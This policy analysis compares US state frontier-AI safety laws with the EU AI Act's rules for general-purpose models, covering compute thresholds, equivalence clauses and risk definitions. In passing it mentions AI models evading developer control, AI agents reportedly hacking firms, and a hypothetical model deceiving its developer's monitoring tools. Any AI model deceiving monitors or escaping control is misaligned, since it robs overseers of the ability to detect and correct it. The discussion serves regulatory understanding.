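# Harmonising US state frontier-AI laws with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

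## The European and American rules for the most powerful AI models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. When those companies offer their models in Europe, they must also obey the European Union's AI Act, and most of them have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. The American and European rules address many of the same dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, and both require companies to assess those dangers and report serious incidents to a public body. But the rules differ in their wording, their deadlines and which bodies receive the reports. Harmonisation here means any change that makes the two sets of rules easier to satisfy together, from shared wording to full recognition of one by the other.

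### General-purpose models, frontier models and training compute

Each of the AI models discussed here can do many tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and running a customer-service line. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the research term "foundation model" for this kind of technology, which takes a great deal of data and computing power to build and then serves as the base for many different products. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable of these, but the state laws define it exactly, as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

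To train a model, a developer runs data through it repeatedly, adjusting its billions of internal values slightly each time. The total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that this takes is the model's training compute. The main European threshold is 10^25 FLOPs, or ten trillion trillion operations.

Legislators use training compute mainly because it has tracked capability. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an international expert report on AI safety, write that larger scale has driven most, but not all, of the recent improvement in models, and that the compute used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year. Developers can also estimate a training run's compute from their hardware and schedule, well before anyone can test the finished model for dangerous abilities. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts most small companies.

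Compute thresholds measure the resources used to train a model, while the law is meant to regulate what the model can do. Ema Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, calls the European threshold "a crude proxy" in *From Code to Compliance* (2025). Prović notes that the experts who drafted the EU code expected the strictest rules to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time, but about 33 models already exceeded the threshold in July 2025. The gap is smaller than it looks, since one company can have several models. Developers also now get part of their gains by using more computing power when a model is running, which a count of training compute misses, and the amount of training needed for any given level of performance has been falling. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more ordinary models, and may miss a capable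 one trained with little compute.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary", and advise lawmakers to make both the number and the choice of measure easy to revise. The EU's threshold is easier to revise than California's, because the Commission can change it through secondary legislation, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the state legislature.

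### The AI Act's two tiers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the chapter's two tiers of duties intact. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes.

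The lower tier, in Article 53, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, a provider being roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. It has to:

- keep technical documentation that the AI Office can ask to see;
- give usable information to the businesses that build products on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

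Providers of free and open-source models escape the two documentation duties, unless the model falls into the upper tier.

That upper tier covers models "with systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOPs. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold. Article 55 also requires providers in this tier to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

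Article 55 gives almost no detail on how to carry out these duties. Prović explains the vagueness as a choice, since detailed rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date before they apply, but notes that loose rules leave companies unsure how to comply. The EU usually fills such gaps by asking European standards bodies for detailed technical standards. Those can take years, and the duties were due to start in August 2025, so the code of practice served as a stopgap.

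### What the code is in law

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice over eleven months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and is the only one that covers largely the same subjects as the American state laws.

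The code is voluntary. On 1 August 2025 the Commission gave its opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, a provider may rely on such a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that refuses to sign the code has the same duties under the Act as one that signs. If it follows neither a code nor a standard, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

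In its chapter on general-purpose AI models, the AI Act attaches a "presumption of conformity" only to harmonised standards, as far as they cover the duty in question. In EU product law, a company with this presumption is treated as compliant unless an authority makes the case that it is not. The code does not carry the presumption, but commentators often overstate the code's effect. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, told readers that the code offers a "presumption of conformity", so regulators will assume that a company adhering to it complies with the Act.

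In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, should have ended any remaining doubt about the legal status of codes of practice. In recital 41, part of the preamble that explains the regulation's purpose, the legislators wrote that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act still mention "an approved code of practice", although that approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 deals with this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate.

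The code still matters in practice. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and Prović expected companies that take another route to face closer scrutiny. But a signature alone proves nothing under EU law. To rely on the code, a company has to follow it, and the Commission is free to check whether it does.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

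### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European duties applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Since that date, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds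 €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Digital Omnibus did not weaken these rules for general-purpose models. Its delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, concern "high-risk" AI systems, which a separate part of the Act covers. It also extended the AI Office's remit to cover most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

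It is less certain whether the AI Office can use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the office's first test: in October 2026 it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from the two companies had hacked other firms, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

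### From SB 1047 to three state laws

The American laws grew out of SB 1047, a bill to control how companies develop powerful models. California's legislature passed it in 2024, but it never became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the bill's most disputed provisions. Before starting to train a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut the model down completely. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties would have risen with the cost of the model's computing power. Critics objected that the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and would hold back open-source development.

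Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence. At his request, the academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the work on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al.), published in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. Under its principle of "trust but verify", policy should draw on developers' expertise, since they know more than anyone else about their own models. It should also make them disclose what they do and give outsiders ways to check it, through whistleblower protection, independent evaluation and a system for reporting harm.

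SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener, follows much of that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it was the first American state law aimed specifically at frontier models. It works mainly through disclosure. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and reduce severe risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and not retaliate against employees who raise the alarm. The law omits SB 1047's shutdown rule, annual audits and 72-hour deadline. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little compared with the 3% of worldwide turnover that the EU can impose.

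New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, began as a tougher law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, subject to chapter amendments, which are changes the governor negotiates with the legislature at the time of signing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025), these amendments removed the ban on release, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted nearly all of California's definitions. New York kept a few features of its own, including the 72-hour deadline and a power for the state's Department of Financial Services to write further rules.

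Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It too stays close to SB 53. The one large addition is that each large developer must pay an independent auditor to check every year that it has followed the required procedures. Two ideas that California dropped after the veto, the fast deadline and the annual audit, are therefore now law in other states. The three statutes have a common core, but they are not a settled text to which the EU's rules could simply be matched.

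Most of the dates below come from METR's comparison of the laws, last updated in July 2026. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Law | Adopted | Takes effect | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024, amended July 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
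| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, later amended | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |

In early December 2026, California's is the only one of the state laws in operation, and nobody will have to comply with all four regimes at once until 1 January 2027.

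### Why the question of alignment arises

Few companies are subject to all of these laws. METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and Meta is also subject to the AI Act, whether or not it signs the EU's code of practice. The laws overlap partly because the American threshold is ten times the European one, so any model that counts as frontier in the US and is offered in the EU is already above the line at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Companies are unlikely to avoid the overlap by building a separate model for each market because, as CSET noted, training at this scale costs too much. The same model, and presumably much the same safety staff, will have to satisfy four sets of rules.

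A single national law would be the obvious way to avoid this within the United States, but no federal statute covers the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with foundation models but has since been rescinded. A White House order of December 2025 put pressure on state AI laws and called for a federal framework, which Congress has not enacted. That leaves the states to write the American rules, while the EU has a longer and more detailed set for many of the same risks.

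Bommasani and colleagues anticipated this, and argued that states could try out new policies while working toward harmonisation, which they thought critical to limiting developers' compliance burdens. Prović was less worried about divergence, arguing that governments already agree on most goals and differ mainly in method. On this view, the differences may be useful for a while because regulators can compare which risk assessments prove predictive. The strength of that argument depends on how much the methods differ and what it costs a company to follow several at once.

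## What harmonisation can mean in law

Complying with California's frontier-AI law does not count as compliance with New York's or Illinois's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both make a developer's duties "cumulative" with its duties under any other law. Complying with the EU AI Act does not count in any of the three states either. Legislators can change this in several ways, which differ greatly in how much control a state keeps.

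The table below orders six forms of harmonisation by how far a company's work under one law helps it under another.

| Form | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published table matching the duties of two laws | Each legislature, for its own law | Each regulator | Each government, under its own law |
| Shared definitions and deadlines | Each legislature, in the same words | Each regulator | Each government, under its own law |
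| Common technical standards | A standards body, whose work both laws refer to | Each regulator | Each government, under its own law |
| One document for several regulators | Each legislature, which decides what the document must contain | Each regulator, reading the same document | Each government, under its own law |
| Equivalence clause | The author of the other rule, once the state has found it strict enough | The state, and the other rule's supervisor if it has one | The state, and the other supervisor if its rule is binding |
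| Safe harbour by signature | The author of the framework that the company signs | Only the framework's supervisor, if it has one | Only the framework's supervisor, if it has the power |

In the first four forms, every government keeps its own law and the power to enforce it. An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy the state's law by meeting the duties of another law the state has designated. Under a safe harbour by signature, the state treats a company as compliant if it has signed another framework, whether or not it meets that framework's duties.

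### Matching tables, standards and shared documents

A matching table only helps people to read the laws. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, set the two statutes side by side and marked the differences. Most of the definitions and disclosure duties were identical. One small difference is that California requires a developer's safety framework to describe how the company "approaches" certain tasks, while New York requires it to describe how the company "handles" them. Gluck thought this probably makes no practical difference, though "handles" may mean that New York expects more than a general description. A cautious company can use such a table to write a single framework that meets the more demanding wording on every point. But the table does not change anyone's duties, and a company that relied on a mistake in it would still have broken the law.

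Shared definitions go a little further, since a model or an incident that counts under one law then counts under the other. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must make recommendations on the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must take account of thresholds in international standards. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, however, the department must align with it as far as California's purposes allow. A European threshold can therefore influence California's definitions, but the department has no duty to follow it.

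Technical standards could connect the American and European rules more directly. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final text of SB 53, requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards into its safety framework. New York and Illinois copied this requirement. It is weak on its own, because a developer could explain that it uses very few standards. But all three states also require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the states can enforce any standards those frameworks include. In the EU, a developer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. If the European standards bodies adopted an international standard that a developer already followed in America, the same engineering work would help it comply with both sets of rules.

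The states already accept some shared documents. California's SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on a new model inside a larger document, such as the system cards that many developers already publish to describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. New York and Illinois have the same provision, though Illinois also requires large developers' risk summaries to be machine-readable. One system card can therefore serve all three states if it contains everything that any of them requires. Each state's attorney general can still decide that the card falls short of that state's law.

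### How New York rewrote its law to match California's

New York's RAISE Act is the clearest example of alignment by shared text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless its entire text was replaced with California's law. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on a version that took much of California's text but kept several New York provisions. The amendments reached the legislature in January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

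Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the changes. New York replaced the original act's "critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries, with California's "catastrophic risk", which begins above 50. The original act identified large developers by their spending on computing power, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total. New York now uses California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. The amended act also no longer covers models made by knowledge distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another.

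New York also copied California's language in the legislative findings at the start of its act. California's legislature had declared that California was leading the world in AI innovation and research, and New York's declares the same about New York.

To match California, New York mostly gave up stricter rules. It dropped the ban on release and the requirement for an annual independent audit. But it also added duties that the original act lacked, including the transparency report and, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its own models. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, note that Hochul never publicly explained the shift. They suggest that California's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

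They also argue that, because the two states aligned, developers have so far escaped the heavy extra burden that supporters of a single federal law had predicted. After Illinois acted, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) went further, calling the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard". That is fair for definitions and safety frameworks, since a company can write one framework for all three states. The procedures differ more. Besides the differences in incident deadlines and audits, New York and Illinois require large developers to register and to pay a share of the regulator's costs, while California does not.

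Nothing obliges the states to keep the wording of their laws the same. New York's regulator can make rules that add reporting and publication duties, while California's agency has no similar power. Courts in the two states could also interpret the same sentence differently.

The legislatures may also diverge again. On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the rewritten act, Senator Andrew Gounardes, an original author of RAISE, introduced a bill to require third-party verification of developers' compliance, according to Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026). The bill would restore something like the audit requirement that New York had just dropped. If it passes, New York's law will move closer to Illinois's and further from California's.

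### California's equivalence clause, step by step

Even where two states use identical words, a company must comply with each law separately. An equivalence clause can remove some of that duplication. California's is in section 22757.13(h) to (j) of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full. It works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document.
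2. A developer that wants to rely on the designated rule declares its intention to the office.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting section, but only "to the extent" that the developer meets the federal rule.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal rule, it has violated California law.
5. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation.

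The office can designate a federal rule only if the rule's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A general rule on reporting data breaches would probably fail the purpose test. If the federal government later weakened a designated rule so that it no longer qualified, the office would have to revoke the designation, so the change would not lower California's standard.

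California's clause includes guidance documents, which usually bind nobody. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that a federal agency with no power to override state law could still publish a voluntary reporting standard, which states could then accept. Under California's clause, such a standard would bind any developer that had declared its reliance on it, since failing to meet it would break state law.

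The clause covers only incident reports. A developer relying on a federal rule would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports and respect the law's whistleblower protections. The federal rule need not require reports to the state, so the California office might not hear of an incident unless federal officials passed the report on.

### The New York and Illinois versions

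New York copied California's clause almost word for word, but closed that gap by requiring a developer that reports under a designated federal rule to send New York a copy of each report at the same time. In the amended text, the clause applies only to the subdivision on reporting incidents, so New York's disclosure duties would still apply in full. Phillips-Robins and Singer therefore describe the clause too broadly when they say it lets a federal rule stand in for the "state transparency standard".

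Illinois calls its version "interoperability", and it could replace much more of the state's law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's role | May designate a federal rule | May designate a federal rule | "Shall" designate one or more federal rules |
| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits |
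| State duties that the rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Duties across the act, though the limits are unclear |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | No duty to send them | Developer must send them | No duty to send them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

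It is uncertain how much of the Illinois act a federal rule would replace under this clause. In the engrossed bill, the version that the first chamber approved, a developer that meets the designated federal rule counts as complying "with this Act". Read literally, that includes the act's whistleblower protections and annual registration, although a federal rule could qualify without containing either. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to the signed law, describes a narrower effect, in which the federal rule replaces only the "corresponding requirements". The narrower reading seems better, because the clause also has the words "to the extent" and because it would be odd if a federal rule that did not mention whistleblowers could release a company from protecting them.

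The agency's duty to designate a rule is also limited, because the rule must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. Congress has not enacted such a rule.

### Federal rules only, and no sign of use

All three clauses cover only federal rules, so no state agency can use them to designate the EU's code of practice, however strict the code is. A legislature that wanted to recognise the code would have to amend its law. The limit looks deliberate, at least in California, where SB 53 refers to international standards in its provisions on safety frameworks and on the yearly review of definitions, but only to federal rules in its equivalence clause.

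The one indirect route is through a federal agency. If an agency issued guidance based on parts of the European code, a state could designate that guidance, provided it met the other conditions. In the other direction, a company could show the Commission its American safety framework as evidence of "alternative adequate means of compliance" with the AI Act, though the Commission would still judge the evidence for itself.

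The clauses do not cover the laws of other states either. A developer that has to report one incident in all three states must file three reports, even though the states share a definition of a critical safety incident.

No state appears to have used its clause. In August 2026, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) directed developers to the state's own reporting portal and mentioned no designated federal rule. The page alone is weak evidence, since the office would designate a rule by regulation and might not update the page. But there is no federal statute to designate, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

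### A broken promise under two kinds of clause

None of the three state laws contains a safe harbour by signature, although OpenAI proposed one to California in 2025. A different Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, shows what one might look like. As introduced, it would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report.

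Under the bill, a developer that had produced a suitable protocol would also count as meeting those conditions if it either "agrees to be bound by" the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the article on codes of practice, or enters an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The bill does not require the developer to then follow the European requirements. A state lawyer could argue that a company that ignored them had never really agreed to be bound, but that would be hard to prove if the company had signed in good faith and grown careless later.

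Suppose a company called Larkfield has an annual turnover of $2 billion and signs an outside framework that requires it to report serious incidents within five days. It discovers that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring tools in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. This is a critical safety incident under all three state laws, but Larkfield tells nobody for two months.

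In the first case, California has an equivalence clause like its present one and has designated this framework under it, and Larkfield has declared that it relies on the framework. Larkfield counts as compliant only as far as it meets the framework's duties. It missed the reporting deadline, so it has broken California law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework has its own supervisor, the supervisor may be able to act too.

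If California instead had a safe harbour by signature, Larkfield's signature would count as compliance, and the attorney general would have no case over the missing report.

Larkfield may still face punishment elsewhere. If the framework is the EU's code and Larkfield offers the model in Europe, the Commission can enforce the AI Act's own duty to report serious incidents. The maximum fine would be 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $60 million, far more than California could impose. If Larkfield has instead signed a voluntary testing agreement with no penalties, it may face no punishment. Either way, California depends on someone else's powers and priorities to enforce a duty it created to protect its own residents.

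A smaller breach also has different results. Suppose Larkfield reports the incident on the tenth day. California's ordinary deadline is 15 days, so a company that had never declared that it relied on the framework would be on time. Under the equivalence clause, Larkfield has violated state law by missing the five-day deadline it chose to rely on. It could withdraw its declaration, but nothing in the clause suggests this would excuse an earlier breach. Companies would therefore have little reason to rely on a stricter rule unless it saved them work elsewhere. Under the safe harbour, the late report has no consequences in California.

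A safe harbour can be turned into an equivalence clause with a small drafting change. The legislature would have to make the protection last only as long as the company meets the framework's duties, and make failure to meet them a breach of state law. The state would also need a way to learn of failures, such as New York's requirement that developers send the state copies of their federal reports.

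## Which companies, models and risks are covered

Letting a company satisfy one law by complying with another helps only if both laws cover that company, and EU and US state laws often cover different companies. The EU sets a lower computing threshold and applies its rules regardless of company size, while the states reserve most of their duties for companies with large revenues. EU and state laws also define risks differently, so a risk assessment that satisfies one law may not meet all the requirements of the other.

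### Computing thresholds and the revenue test

The EU's stricter tier begins at 10^25 FLOPs, though the AI Office may exempt a model above that threshold or add one below it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the lower tier's threshold at 10^23 FLOPs. Neither tier depends on the developer's revenue.

Under the state laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs. Under California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a company also qualifies if it starts a training run intending to exceed that threshold. Frontier developers of any size must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also write a safety framework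 and publish summaries of their risk assessments.

"Large" means more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A small laboratory that belongs to a high-revenue group can therefore count as large. A fast-growing company that passes the threshold does not face the full duties until the following January. The threshold was originally $100 million. The bill's drafters raised it to answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

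The revenue test fits badly with the advice California commissioned. The Open Legal Blog Archive quotes a warning from Bommasani and colleagues that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its headcount, "may inadvertently ignore key players". A revenue threshold has the same weakness, because a well-funded new company can train a very large model before it earns much revenue.

### How fine-tuning and later training count

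Developers usually keep training a model after the main run, for example by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. The state definitions add the compute used in this later training to the original total. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 FLOPs for the main run and 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9×10^25, so this is not a frontier model. If the developer later uses another 2×10^25 for an upgrade, the total rises to 1.1×10^26 and the state laws apply to the upgraded version.

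The AI Act also counts cumulative computation. Under its preamble, the total includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not mention. A developer that uses an existing model to write much of the training data for a new one could therefore reach a higher total under the AI Act than under the state laws.

A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model has light transparency duties in the EU, according to CSIS. It probably has none in California, where a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

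### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing power developers use, tracked three models above 10^26 FLOPs in May 2026. CSIS names them as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the European threshold covers about eighteen models and the American one three.

The actual numbers are almost certainly higher, because the count leaves out models whose training compute is undisclosed and developers have released more models since May. None of the three models is from Anthropic or Google, yet METR lists both companies as subject to the state laws. The estimates also depend heavily on which models a tracker includes. Prović's figure for models above the European threshold was about 33 in July 2025, well above the CSIS figure ten months later, although a model above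 the threshold cannot later fall below it.

SB 53's legal test depends on the computing power a developer actually used, whether or not outsiders can estimate it, and some of the law's duties apply to companies below the revenue threshold. CSIS's inference that the law would cover only the three models on Epoch's list, and so only xAI and OpenAI, is therefore too narrow.

Outsiders have little way to check which companies California's SB 53 covers. EU rules require a provider to notify the Commission when its model passes the threshold, but SB 53 has no similar requirement. Registration rules in New York and Illinois will give those states a list of large developers from 2027.

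### Models that never leave the company

The EU's rules cover more of the models on the market than the US state laws do, but may cover fewer of the models that companies don't release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which METR quotes, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". METR reads the stricter duties as applying to a model that "is or will be deployed in the EU", so an unreleased model is covered if its developer plans to sell it there. A model that a company builds only to speed up its own research may not be covered.

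The state laws cover frontier models that their developers use only internally. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a frontier model, and large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use. This is an important exception to CSIS's conclusion that the EU regime covers more models than any state law.

### Which dangers count

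The table compares the dangers that the EU's code tells companies to assess with those in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

| Danger | EU code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered if the model gives expert-level assistance |
| Cyberattack | Covered | Covered if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Covered | Covered if the model evades its developer or user |
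| Harmful manipulation | Covered | Not covered |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting alone | Not listed separately | Covered |
| Wider harms, such as violations of fundamental rights | Covered | Not covered |
| How severe the harm must be | "Significant impact", with no number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |

The code and the state definition overlap only partly on cyberattacks. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, approving each move, the code's cyber offence category covers the risk. The attack probably falls outside the state definition, no matter how many patients die, because humans oversee the model throughout.

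Under the state laws, a risk must both meet the harm threshold and arise from one of the listed causes. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer on SB 53 presents these as alternatives, which would make the law far broader than it is. If a model helped cause a $2 billion stock-market panic by spreading rumours, the damage would meet the threshold, but the law would not cover the risk because spreading rumours is not a listed cause.

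The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. If a model acting alone defrauded 200,000 people of $10,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, and theft by false pretence is on the list. A court would still have to decide whether this was one incident or 200,000. The states also exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form, unless the other source is also an AI model of this general kind.

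CSIS concludes, mostly correctly, that the EU covers more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law. The exception is that the states list crimes a model commits on its own, such as theft or killing, and the EU's code of practice does not. However, a model that does these things has usually escaped somebody's control, and the code covers loss of control. A company could satisfy both sides with a single assessment, but it would have to add manipulation to the state list and look for harms well below the states' threshold of 50 deaths.

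### Three invented developers

We assume all three state laws are in force and apply to the companies below, each of which has one model. Corley appears twice, first as a company that sells in the EU and then as one that doesn't.

| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | 3×10^25 | $2 billion | Stricter tier | No duties |
| Birchall | 2×10^26 | $200 million | Stricter tier | Basic duties only |
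| Corley | 2×10^26 | $10 billion | Stricter tier | Full duties |
| Corley, with no EU sales | 2×10^26 | $10 billion | No duties | Full duties |

Ashdown is rich, but its model is somewhat behind the frontier. Under the EU rules it has all the duties of the stricter tier, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. Under the state laws its revenue is irrelevant, because its model was trained with less than 10^26 floating-point operations.

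Birchall has trained a much larger model but has little income. The EU treats it like any other provider in the stricter tier, with a maximum fine of €15 million. California requires it to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but does not require a safety framework. METR describes the penalty of up to $1 million as applying to large frontier developers, so California could not fine Birchall under that provision for failing to report an incident.

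Corley must obey all the laws in full while it sells in Europe, and it is the only one of the three companies that could save much work through mutual recognition. If it leaves the European market, the AI Act no longer applies to it. Recognition of European compliance would then save it no work, and any state duty copied from Europe would be new work.

### What a state would gain and lose by moving to 10^25

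If a state lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, companies could use nearly the same list of models on both sides of the Atlantic. On CSIS's figures, the state would add about fifteen models to the three it covers now. The lower threshold would also keep some models covered as better training methods reduce the computing power they need. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10^26 FLOPs to train when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take only 10^25 by early 2030.

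The main drawback of a lower threshold is that the law would be less focused. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Training compute is growing fourfold a year, so leading models go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months, and the companies at the front will pass both thresholds anyway. A lower threshold would mostly add older models and companies like Ashdown, and state agencies would have to read their reports. If the state kept the revenue test, though, smaller companies would have only the basic duties.

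If California copied only the EU's threshold, it would also be stricter than the EU in one respect, because Ashdown can ask the Commission to exempt its model but no California agency can exempt it. The two thresholds could also soon differ again, because the Commission can revise its threshold more easily than California can.

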